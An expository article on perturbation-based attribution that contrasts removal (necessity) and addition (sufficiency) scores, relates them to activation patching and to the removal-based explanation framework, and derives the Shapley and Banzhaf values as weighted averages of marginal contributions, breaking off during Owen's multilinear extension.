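# Shapley and Banzhaf averaging between necessity and sufficiency in attribution

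## What do removing an element and adding it alone each measure?

Attribution methods score the parts of a machine-learning system by how much each part matters to something the system does. A part may be an input feature, such as the income field on a loan application, a component inside the model, such as an attention head in a language model (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), or a single training example. Many of these methods use perturbation, which means removing parts or putting them back and recording how the behaviour changes. The result depends on which other parts are present, so removing each part from the complete system and adding each part to an empty one can produce very different rankings. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, two scores from cooperative game theory, average a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts.

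### Elements, coalitions and the value function

Cooperative game theory studies how groups of players produce value together and how they might divide it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, used its vocabulary to describe 26 existing explanation methods for input features, and the same vocabulary fits components and training examples. An *element* is whatever receives a score, and N is the set of all n elements. A *coalition* S is a set of elements that are present while the others are absent. The *value function* v assigns each coalition a number v(S), the behaviour the experimenter measures when only the elements in S are present, such as a predicted probability, an accuracy, or a loss with its sign reversed. Since n elements form 2ⁿ coalitions, v is a table with eight entries for three elements and more than a million for twenty.

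Most models cannot run with an element missing, so the experimenter has to simulate its absence by setting it to zero, giving it a default value, borrowing its value from another input, or retraining the model without it. The choice of method changes v.

The *marginal contribution* of element i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in value when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Each element has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the others. Two of them have names here, because so many experiments use them:

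- removal score of i = v(N) − v(N \ {i})
- addition score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

Here N \ {i} means all the elements except i, and ∅ is the empty coalition. Occlusion, which covers one patch of an image at a time, produces removal scores, as do tests that drop or shuffle one feature. Fitting a predictor to each feature alone produces addition scores.

In ordinary logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples of air, which is necessary for human life, and being a mammal, which is sufficient for having a spine. The removal score tests necessity because it takes away only i, so if the behaviour collapses, the other elements could not sustain it without i. The addition score tests sufficiency because only i is present, so any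 behaviour that appears did not depend on the other elements.

Researchers who study the insides of language models call both tests activation patching. They run a model on two similar prompts, for instance "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copy selected internal activations from one run into the other. Copying from the altered ("corrupted") prompt's run into the original ("clean") one is *noising*, a form of removal. Copying in the other direction is *denoising*, a form of addition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that noising tests what is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising tests what is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other.

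A late component can pass a sufficiency test alone because its stored activation already contains the results of earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which recognises the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, although noising shows that the head and both words are necessary too.

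### OR and AND

The tests can contradict each other even in systems with only two elements. In an OR system, either element alone is enough to produce the behaviour, while in an AND system both are required.

| Elements present | v in OR | v in AND |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |

In OR, the removal score of A is v({A, B}) − v({B}) = 1 − 1 = 0, and its addition score is v({A}) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 = 1. In AND, its removal score is 1 − 0 = 1 and its addition score is 0 − 0 = 0. B has the same scores as A in both systems. An experimenter who only removes elements would conclude that neither A nor B matters in OR, and one who only adds each element alone would conclude the same about AND.

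In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a third kind of gate, the ADDER, in which contributions sum. If A and B each supply half of the behaviour, both tests give ½ for each. They show that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but misses part or all of an OR gate, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but misses part or all of an AND gate. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant components.

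Subtracting one score from the other gives the size of the disagreement:

removal score − addition score = v(N) − v(N \ {i}) − v({i}) + v(∅)

This is −1 in OR, +1 in AND and 0 in the ADDER. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding quantity for activation patching and identifies it as an interaction, which is how much a component's effect depends on the state of everything that bypasses it. The paper also measures how much this interaction changes the ranking of attention heads in real models. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores was 0.996 in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. On two tasks whose prompts differed more, it was about 0.51, and in larger versions of GPT-2 it fell as low as 0.15 and 0.10.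 The disagreement is therefore sometimes negligible, and its size depends a good deal on how much the experimenter's substitute for "absent" differs from the original.

The subtraction only makes sense if both scores use the same substitute. In a theoretical preprint, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) analyses a model whose components add up and whose decision is the sign of the total. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the current input, for a total of −1, and each would contribute +1 on a second input. Replacing one component's contribution with its value from the second input gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting one component gives −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Khemais constructs cases in which replacing any one component changes the decision but deleting any one does not, and proves that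 neither effect bounds the other. Replacement measures how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while deletion measures its whole contribution on the current input. A researcher who compared the two scores could mistake that difference for redundancy, even though the components don't interact.

### Two elements that back each other up

The running example from here on is a three-element system that combines the two gates. The behaviour occurs (v = 1) when A is present with B or C; otherwise v = 0. B and C are backups for each other, and neither has any effect without A.

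| Elements present | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, C | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

The removal score of A is v({A, B, C}) − v({B, C}) = 1 − 0 = 1. For B it is 1 − v({A, C}) = 0, and for C it is 1 − v({A, B}) = 0. All three addition scores are 0, because no element produces the behaviour alone.

| Element | Removal score | Addition score |
|---|---|---|
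| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

B and C look useless by both tests. A fourth element D that did nothing would get the same two scores. Yet removing B and C together takes v from 1 to 0, while removing D never changes v. Removing B alone has no effect because C can take its place, and adding B alone has no effect because B needs A.

Running both tests and comparing them is therefore not a complete remedy. Chen and colleagues, and after them *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), sort connections by which procedure finds them. Those found only by noising are assigned to AND gates, and those found only by denoising to OR gates. Applied to the single-element scores here, this rule classifies A correctly but misses B and C. Chen and colleagues' analysis does assume that each gate connects directly to the output, though, and in this system the OR of B and C reaches the output only through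 an AND with A. The gap between the two scores doesn't reveal the problem either. For B it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, the same as for an element in a purely additive system, because the effects of B's dependence on A and its redundancy with C cancel.

Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name movers write the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three and found that the model's margin in favour of the right name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads had taken over. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable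 from an irrelevant component when each component is measured separately in the intact model. This holds for every such measurement they consider, including the component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it.

Real backups are rarely as perfect as B and C. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so a removal test would detect only the remaining 30%. The exact zeros in the table are idealised, and in practice a redundant component more often gets a score that is too small but not zero.

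### Single elements and sets of elements

Neither B nor C is necessary on its own, but the pair is. Necessity and sufficiency therefore apply to sets as well as to single elements, and whether a set has either property can't be inferred from whether its members do. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties with a tolerance ε. A set of input features is ε-sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the prediction within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if removing that set brings the prediction within ε of the baseline, which is the average prediction when the model has no information about the input. In the notation used here, with ε = 0, S is sufficient when v(S) = v(N) and necessary when v(N \ S) = v(∅).

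| Set S | v(S) | Sufficient? | v(N \ S) | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | no | 1 | no |
| C | 0 | no | 1 | no |
| A, B | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| A, C | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| B, C | 0 | no | 0 | yes |
| A, B, C | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |

Calling {B, C} necessary means that the system needs at least one of the two, but not necessarily both. {A, B} is sufficient even though the full system could do without B. A set can also be sufficient without being necessary. In the OR system, {A} has the full value by itself, but removing it changes nothing because B remains.

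Experimenters test sets of components directly when they have a hypothesis about which ones produce a behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, set every component to zero except a proposed circuit and checked whether the circuit alone reproduced the behaviour. A circuit can pass such a test and still be wrong. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that every subset of components which includes the important ones should be sufficient, because two components may be removable together but not separately. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the output by 5. Someone who tested only the joint deletion would wrongly conclude that both are unimportant.

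Some methods search for small sufficient or necessary sets instead of scoring elements. Attribution scoring is harder because it must compress the whole table of v into one number per element.

### Graded scores and strict conditions

Because v is usually continuous, the scores are not generally yes-or-no answers like the zeros and ones above. If v(N) = 1 and v(∅) = 0, a removal score of 0.3 means that the other elements reach 0.7 without i. The score measures how far the others fall short, and it is only loosely a "degree of necessity".

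Other graded definitions measure different things. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin and colleagues define the sufficiency of a factor as the probability of the outcome given the factor, and its necessity as the probability of the factor given the outcome. They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) bases the necessity of a feature value on how often changing that feature alone changes the model's output.

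Watson and colleagues also prove that, for a yes-or-no prediction, v(S) measures the sufficiency of S if v(S) is the average prediction with S held fixed and the remaining features redrawn at random. Every marginal contribution is then a change in the sufficiency of some coalition. The removal score is the change when i joins last and completes the set, and the addition score is the change when i joins first.

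Unlike the strict terms, graded scores can also be negative. Some attention heads lower the score of the right answer, so keeping more elements does not always produce more of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 heads lowered the margin for the right name by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads of the circuit known to produce that name.

In the running example, B has four marginal contributions: 0 when it joins the empty coalition, 1 when it joins A, 0 when it joins C, and 0 when it joins A and C. The addition score uses only the first and the removal score only the last, so both leave out B's only nonzero contribution. An average of all four would be above zero, which would distinguish B from the useless D. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages of this kind, with different weights. This leaves the question of whether such an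 average settles the disagreement between necessity and sufficiency or only combines two different answers into one number.

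## How does one framework describe so many attribution methods?

Researchers in computer vision, statistics and game theory developed attribution methods separately and described them in different terms. Covert and colleagues showed that three choices are nevertheless enough to specify each of their 26 methods:

1. the *removal method*, which simulates the absence of an element;
2. the *behaviour*, which is the quantity the experimenter measures while elements are absent;
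3. the *summary*, which turns the measurements into an explanation.

The removal method and the behaviour together determine the value function v. The summary then condenses v into scores or, in some methods, a short list of important elements.

The choices are independent, so a researcher can change one and keep the others. Someone who replaces image patches with zeros and reports removal scores could keep the zeros and report Shapley values instead. Covert and colleagues built 68 new methods by recombining choices. They also note that the approach works for any function that can accommodate missing inputs. To score training examples, for instance, v(S) could be the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S.

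### Named methods and their choices

Eight widely used methods illustrate the range.

| Method | Removal method | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set the feature to zero | one prediction | removal score |
| Permutation test | shuffle the feature's values across the dataset | loss on the dataset | removal score |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | retrain the model without the feature | loss on the dataset | removal score |
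| Univariate predictors | train a separate model on each feature | loss on the dataset | addition score |
| RISE | set features to zero | one prediction | mean of v over coalitions that include the feature |
| LIME (for images) | use a default value, such as grey | one prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
| SHAP | average over values from the data | one prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | average over values from the data | loss on the dataset | Shapley value |

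Occlusion and RISE differ only in the summary. SHAP and SAGE can use the same removal method and summary, in which case they differ only in the behaviour they explain, which is one prediction for SHAP and the model's performance on a whole dataset for SAGE.

The full table in a shorter version of the paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), has 29 rows because some methods have variants. Eleven rows use the Shapley value, six use the removal score, and only one, the univariate predictors, uses the addition score. None uses the Banzhaf value, although RISE comes close. So among the methods that measure one marginal contribution per feature, tests of necessity far outnumber tests of sufficiency. One likely reason is that an input with one feature missing still resembles the training data, while an input with only one feature present does not.

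The imbalance reverses among methods that select a set of features. Six rows search for a small set that gives v a high value by itself, which is a search for a sufficient set. Only one, Meaningful Perturbations, searches for a small set whose removal gives v a low value, which is a search for a necessary set. A method called Masking Model looks for both properties at once. It chooses the set S that maximises

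v(S) − γ·v(N \ S) − λ·(size of S)

where γ sets how much the method values necessity relative to sufficiency, and λ penalises large sets.

### How the behaviour changes the scores

Methods that explain a prediction give a positive score to a feature that raises the predicted probability, whether or not the prediction is correct. Methods that explain the loss use the true label and give a positive score to a feature that makes the prediction more accurate. Covert and colleagues negate the loss so that v normally rises when informative features are added. Other methods compare the prediction from a subset of features with the model's prediction from all features, so they favor features that reproduce the model's output even where that output is wrong.

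The choice of v also affects whether the removal and addition scores agree. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 with no features, 0.2 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.8 with both. If v is the probability, the addition score of A is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and its removal score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If v is the logarithm of the probability (the usual classification loss with its sign reversed), the two scores are equal, because A doubles the probability with or without B. A and B therefore interact on the probability scale but are additive on the logarithmic scale. An experimenter who finds that necessity and sufficiency disagree should check whether the disagreement survives a change of scale. It does survive in the OR and AND systems, because each has only two output values and rescaling them cannot make the contributions equal.

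### Four scores as weighted averages

Covert and colleagues use a result from game theory to connect the summaries. The removal score, the addition score, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value all have the form

score of i = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. The weights w(S) are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over these coalitions. Game theorists call a score of this form a *probabilistic value*. It is i's average marginal contribution to a coalition drawn from that distribution.

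The removal score weights only the coalition of all the other elements, and the addition score weights only the empty coalition. The Banzhaf value weights all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions equally. The Shapley value gives each coalition *size* the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. In the running example, where the behaviour needs A together with B or C, the weights for B are as follows.

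| Coalition that B joins | Marginal contribution | Removal weight | Addition weight | Banzhaf weight | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Score of B** | | **0** | **0** | **1/4** | **1/6** |

The average of the removal and addition scores is also a probabilistic value, with weights of ½, 0, 0 and ½, but it still gives B a score of zero.

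A probabilistic value always lies between an element's smallest and largest marginal contributions. If i contributes the same amount to every coalition, as in the ADDER, all probabilistic values give it that amount. So if two of them give i different amounts on the same v, the effect of i must depend on which other elements are present. Two probabilistic values can also give i the same amount when its effect does depend on the other elements, as B shows.

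*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) places these scores in a hierarchy of nested classes. The broadest class contains every weighted sum of the entries of v. The next contains the weighted sums of marginal contributions, followed by the probabilistic values and then the *semivalues*, whose weights depend only on coalition size. All four scores are semivalues. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that is efficient, meaning that its scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

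### How RISE departs from the Banzhaf value

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides random parts of an image and averages the model's output over the trials in which a given pixel stayed visible. In the simplest description, each pixel stays visible independently with probability ½. The score of pixel i is then the mean of the model's output v over all coalitions that include i.

The Banzhaf value is the mean of v over the coalitions that include i minus the mean over those that do not. RISE omits the subtraction, and its scores are therefore not averages of marginal contributions. In the running example with a useless fourth element D, the two summaries give:

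| Element | Mean of v with the element | Mean of v without it | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |

RISE would report the second column, in which D scores 3/8 although it never changes anything. Gevaert and Saeys give another example, with three players. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition, but its score, the mean value of the coalitions that include it, is 4.25 because it also counts what the other players produce. If player 2 added 3 more to every coalition it joined, player 1's score would rise to 5.75 even though player 1 still added only 1, while its Banzhaf value would remain 1.

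The order of the elements survives. Since half of all coalitions include i, the mean of v over all coalitions is halfway between the mean with i and the mean without it, which gives

mean of v with i = mean of v over all coalitions + ½ × Banzhaf value of i

The first term on the right is the same for every element, so a picture that shows only the most important regions would look the same under either summary. The difference matters to someone who reads the scores as amounts, compares them between images, or wants to know whether a region's effect is zero or negative. This equivalence holds for the simplified description, but the real method draws coarse masks and enlarges them smoothly, so neighbouring pixels disappear together and some are only partly hidden.

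### The same scores from fitting an additive model

LIME takes a different route. It approximates v with an additive model, in which each element contributes a fixed amount wherever it appears. The model predicts b₀ for the empty coalition and adds bᵢ for each element i that is present. LIME chooses the coefficients by weighted least squares, which means that it minimises

Σ π(S) · (b₀ + Σ bᵢ − v(S))²

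The outer sum runs over all coalitions and the inner sum over the elements in S. The *kernel* π(S) weights the error on coalition S. The coefficients b₁ to bₙ are the scores. LIME lets the user choose the kernel and often adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Covert and colleagues show that without the penalty, four kernels give the four familiar scores. Here s is the number of elements in S, and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.

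| Score | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Removal score | 1 if s is n − 1 or n, otherwise 0 |
| Addition score | 1 if s is 0 or 1, otherwise 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 for every coalition |
| Shapley value | (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)] |

The addition kernel gives weight only to the empty coalition and the n single-element coalitions, so the additive model, which has n + 1 coefficients, can match v exactly on all of them. Matching the empty coalition gives b₀ = v(∅), and matching {i} gives b₀ + bᵢ = v({i}), so bᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅). Similarly, under the removal kernel the model matches v at N and at each N \ {i}, which gives bᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i}). The two scores therefore describe v exactly near the empty coalition and near N, respectively, but an additive model that uses either score may be badly wrong on all other coalitions.

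With equal weights, the model usually can't match every coalition. Covert and colleagues cite a proof by Hammer and Holzman that the coefficients of the best fit are the Banzhaf values, and add their own. At the best fit, the errors sum to zero over all coalitions and over the coalitions that include i, so they also sum to zero over the coalitions without i. The fitted model therefore has the same mean as v in each of these two groups, with and without i. Every other element is present in exactly half the coalitions of each group, so its contribution cancels when the means are subtracted, leaving bᵢ equal to the difference between v's two means, which is the Banzhaf value.

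The Shapley kernel has s · (n − s) in its denominator, which is zero for the empty coalition and the full set, so both get infinite weight. Any error on either one would make the total weighted error infinite, so the fit must satisfy b₀ = v(∅) and b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ = v(N). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b₁ + … + bₙ = v(N) − v(∅), which is the efficiency property. In practice, the computation imposes these two equations as constraints instead of using infinite weights.

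Among the remaining coalitions, the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. For ten elements, a coalition of size 1 or 9 has a weight of 9 / (10 · 1 · 9) = 0.1, while one of size 5 has a weight of 9 / (252 · 5 · 5), or about 0.0014. An error on a single element or on a set missing one element therefore counts 70 times as much as an error on a set of five.

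### The four fits in OR

For the Banzhaf value in the OR system, total squared error is smallest when b₀ = ¼ and A and B each have a coefficient of ½. The model then predicts ¼ for the empty coalition, ¾ for A alone, ¾ for B alone and 1¼ for both, with errors of +¼, −¼, −¼ and +¼ respectively. The four errors sum to zero, and so do the two for coalitions that include A, as the proof requires.

For the Shapley value, the constraints set b₀ to 0 and make the two coefficients add up to 1. The single elements have equal weight, so the best solution gives ½ to each.

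| Elements present | v in OR | Removal fit | Addition fit | Banzhaf fit | Shapley fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |
| **Coefficient of A** | | **0** | **1** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

No additive model can match OR on all four coalitions, so the choice of kernel determines where the error falls. The removal fit is wrong only at the empty coalition, and the addition fit only at the full set. The Banzhaf fit spreads its error over all four coalitions. The Shapley fit is exact at the empty coalition and the full set, but wrong at the single elements.

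This unification has a precedent in work on voting and on functions of yes-or-no variables. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) weights each coalition by its probability when elements join independently. If each of n elements joins with probability p, a coalition S of s elements has weight pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the coefficient of i is its expected marginal contribution when each other element is present with probability p. At p = ½ the weights are equal and the coefficient is the Banzhaf value. The coefficient approaches the removal score as p approaches 1, because the other elements are almost always present, and the addition score as p approaches 0.

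Faigle and Grabisch (2018) prove in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* that every linear score solves some least-squares problem, so a least-squares derivation does not by itself make a score good. One direction of their proof is almost trivial, since any score is the closest point to itself. The four kernels are informative because they share one simple objective and differ only in their weights. Covert and colleagues note that some other kernels, used in the same objective, give a nonzero score to an element that never changes v, so LIME with an arbitrary kernel can assign importance to a useless feature.

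### What it means for an input feature to be absent

Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to remove an input feature. The simplest replace it with a fixed value, such as zero or grey. This takes little computation, but the fixed value can itself be informative. If a black pixel already has the value zero, replacing it with zero changes nothing, so the pixel scores zero even where its being black distinguishes one handwritten digit from another.

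A second approach averages the model's output over many replacement values. These values can come from different sources, some of which produce more realistic inputs than others. Suppose the model assesses a 19-year-old student's loan application and the experimenter removes income and savings.

- *Uniform*: draw each value at random from its whole range, so that rare incomes are as likely as common ones.
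- *Product of marginals*: draw income and savings separately from the dataset, possibly from two different applicants.
- *Joint marginal*: copy both from one randomly chosen applicant. They fit each other, but they may not fit a 19-year-old student.
- *Conditional*: draw both from applicants who share the features that remain, in this case other 19-year-old students.

Some methods instead use a model that can handle missing features. An experimenter can train a separate model for every subset, train one model with features randomly missing, or train a *surrogate* that imitates the original model's output from partial inputs. For images, an experimenter can also use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content, or blur the image. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because the blurred image still depends on the original pixels. A large object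 such as a mountain remains recognisable. They make the same objection to LIME for tabular data, which can replace a category with any category except the original, so the original value still influences the result.

Their argument for the conditional distribution starts with the classifier's output f(x), which approximates the probability of a class given all the features. So v(S) should be the probability of that class given only the features in S. By the laws of probability, this is the average of f over the possible values of the missing features, each weighted by its probability given the features in S. For any assumed distribution of the data, this is the only rule that keeps the predictions for different subsets consistent. If the assumed distribution is the real one, the rule is conditional averaging.

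Several other methods are consistent with a simplified data distribution. Fixed values correspond to a distribution in which each feature always has its default value, and the product of marginals to one in which features are independent. The joint marginal agrees with the real distribution only if the features are independent. With conditional averaging, if the model is optimal and v is its average performance under cross-entropy loss, v(S) equals the information that the features in S carry about the label, plus a constant.

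The argument is sound for learning what the features reveal about the label, but much weaker for learning what the model computes. Suppose a model reads an applicant's income band and outputs +1 for high and −1 for low, and the two bands are equally common. A second column, the tax band, always matches the income band, but the model does not use it. For an applicant with a high income, the two removal methods give different value functions.

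| Features present | v with the marginal distribution | v with the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| income band | 1 | 1 |
| tax band | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional column has the same scores as the OR system. The tax band reveals the income band, so either feature is sufficient and neither is necessary. The income band has a removal score of 0 although it is the only feature the model uses, and the tax band has an addition score of 1 although the model ignores it. With the marginal distribution, the income band scores 1 and the tax band scores 0 on both tests. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this property of the conditional distribution and suggest other removal methods for users who care about the model's mechanism. Redundancy in v can therefore come from the data as well as from the model, and a reader cannot tell which from the scores alone.

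The case for the conditional distribution treats an absent feature as an unknown that the known features help to predict, so it doesn't carry over directly to the other kinds of element. A researcher who disables an attention head usually wants to know what the rest of the model computes without it, and a plausible guess at the head's output could restore the information the researcher meant to remove. A training example requires no guess, because retraining the model without the example removes it.

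### What the framework leaves out and leaves open

The framework covers only methods that remove whole elements. It leaves out gradient and propagation methods, which do not need to evaluate the model on coalitions of features. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up these responses along a path from a reference input to the real one. Propagation methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation distribute the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to a fixed rule.

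Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a wider scheme that includes both families and classifies methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the *conservation rule*, which fixes the quantity that a propagation method distributes. They consider the value function often the most consequential choice in methods based on the Shapley value. Their survey also cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes different assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions with the scores.

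Gevaert and Saeys keep the structure of three choices but restrict it to methods that assign scores, which lets them define each choice more strictly. They also extend it to scores for groups of features. They still call choosing a method objectively an open problem. Different methods do best on different measures of explanation quality, and methods that satisfy the same axioms can give contradictory results in practice.

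Covert and colleagues recommend the Shapley value as the most complete summary, because it divides all of v(N) − v(∅) among the elements while taking their interactions into account, though they add that the right choice may depend on the use. A complete summary doesn't necessarily answer a specific question. A bank that wants to stop collecting one field and keep all the others needs that field's removal score, and a clinic that can afford only one test needs the addition scores. The Shapley value averages over many coalitions that neither will face. In the OR system, it gives A and B ½ each, even though the bank could drop either one without loss if it kept the other.

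## How do the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over coalitions?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the same marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight they give each coalition. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such weights as an assumption about which coalitions are more likely or more relevant.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where Lionel Penrose in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 measured the power of one member of a voting body. Gevaert and Saeys explain that in a yes-or-no vote, a member's Banzhaf value is the probability of having the swing vote, which turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The running example can be read as such a vote. If A has two votes, B and C have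 one each, and a motion needs three, it passes exactly when A and at least one of B and C vote for it.

### Shapley: random orders

Suppose the elements join an empty system one at a time. The Shapley value of an element is the average change in v when it joins, taken over all n! possible orders of the n elements. The running example has three elements and therefore six orders, and in each order v rises from 0 to 1 at one step.

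| Order of joining | Element that raises v to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A raises v in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C each do so in one order and get 1/6.

To turn orders into weights, count the orders in which exactly the members of a coalition S come before i. If S has s members, they can arrive in s! different orders, and the n − s − 1 elements that come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. This gives

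Shapley value of i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. The weight is the probability that exactly S precedes i, as Sarpong and Commey put it. Since i is equally likely to be in any position, the number of elements ahead of it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or anything up to n − 1. Each coalition size therefore gets a total weight of 1/n. Faigle and Grabisch obtain the same weights without mentioning orders, by assuming that all sizes are equally likely and that all coalitions of one size are equally likely.

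### Banzhaf: random subsets

For the Banzhaf value, flip a fair coin for each of the other elements to decide whether it is present, then measure the marginal contribution of i. Every coalition has the same probability, so

Banzhaf value of i = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In the running example, A gets 3/4 and B and C get 1/4 each, as calculated earlier. The three scores add up to 1.25, although v rises by only 1 from the empty system to the full one.

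When every coalition gets equal weight, coalitions of middling size get more total weight than small or large ones, because there are far more of them. Naudot and colleagues plot the weights for eight players. The totals for each size are as follows.

| Size of the coalition that i joins | Number of coalitions | Total Shapley weight | Total Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
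| 1 | 7 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 35 | 12.5% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 35 | 12.5% | 27.3% |
| 5 | 21 | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 7 | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.8% |

The imbalance grows with n. With 101 elements, coalitions of 40 to 60 members carry about 96% of the Banzhaf weight and about 21% of the Shapley weight.

The first row of the table corresponds to the addition score and the last row to the removal score. With twenty elements, each score has a weight of 5% in the Shapley value but only about 0.0002% in the Banzhaf value. In a large system, the Banzhaf value therefore depends very little on either score. It describes an element's effect when roughly half of the others are missing.

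The Banzhaf value's emphasis on coalitions with about half the players can be an advantage if those coalitions give the most reliable measurements. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) examined how much the scores of training examples depend on the chosen measure of model performance. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, different measures agreed most about contributions to medium-sized training sets, so the Banzhaf ranking was more stable than the Shapley ranking. On another dataset, the two rankings were about equally stable.

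### One curve that contains all four scores

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a construction that links all four scores. It replaces the fair coin with a biased one. Let each of the other elements be present independently with probability p, and let g(p) be the expected marginal contribution of i:

g(p) = Σ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

g(p) is the same quantity that Marichal and Mathonet obtain by least squares. g(0) is the addition score, g(1) is the removal score and g(½) is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average of g(p) over all p from 0 to 1, which equals its integral over that range.

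Owen derived this from what he called the *multilinear extension* of v. The value function is defined only for coalitions, in which each element is either present or absent. The extension also accepts probabilities. If element j is present with probability xⱼ, the expected value of v is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ [product of xⱼ over j in S] · [product of (1 − xⱼ) over j not in S] · v(S)

with the sum now running over all coalitions. When every probability is 0 or 1, f equals v. When all the probabilities except xᵢ are fixed, f is a straight line in xᵢ. The slope of that line is the value of f with i certainly present minus its value with i certainly absent, which is the expected marginal contribution of i. Setting the other probabilities to p gives g(p).

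In the running example the behaviour needs A and at least one of B and C. The probability that at least one of B and C is present is x_B + x_C − x_B·x_C, so

f = x_A · (x_B + x_C − x_B·x_C)

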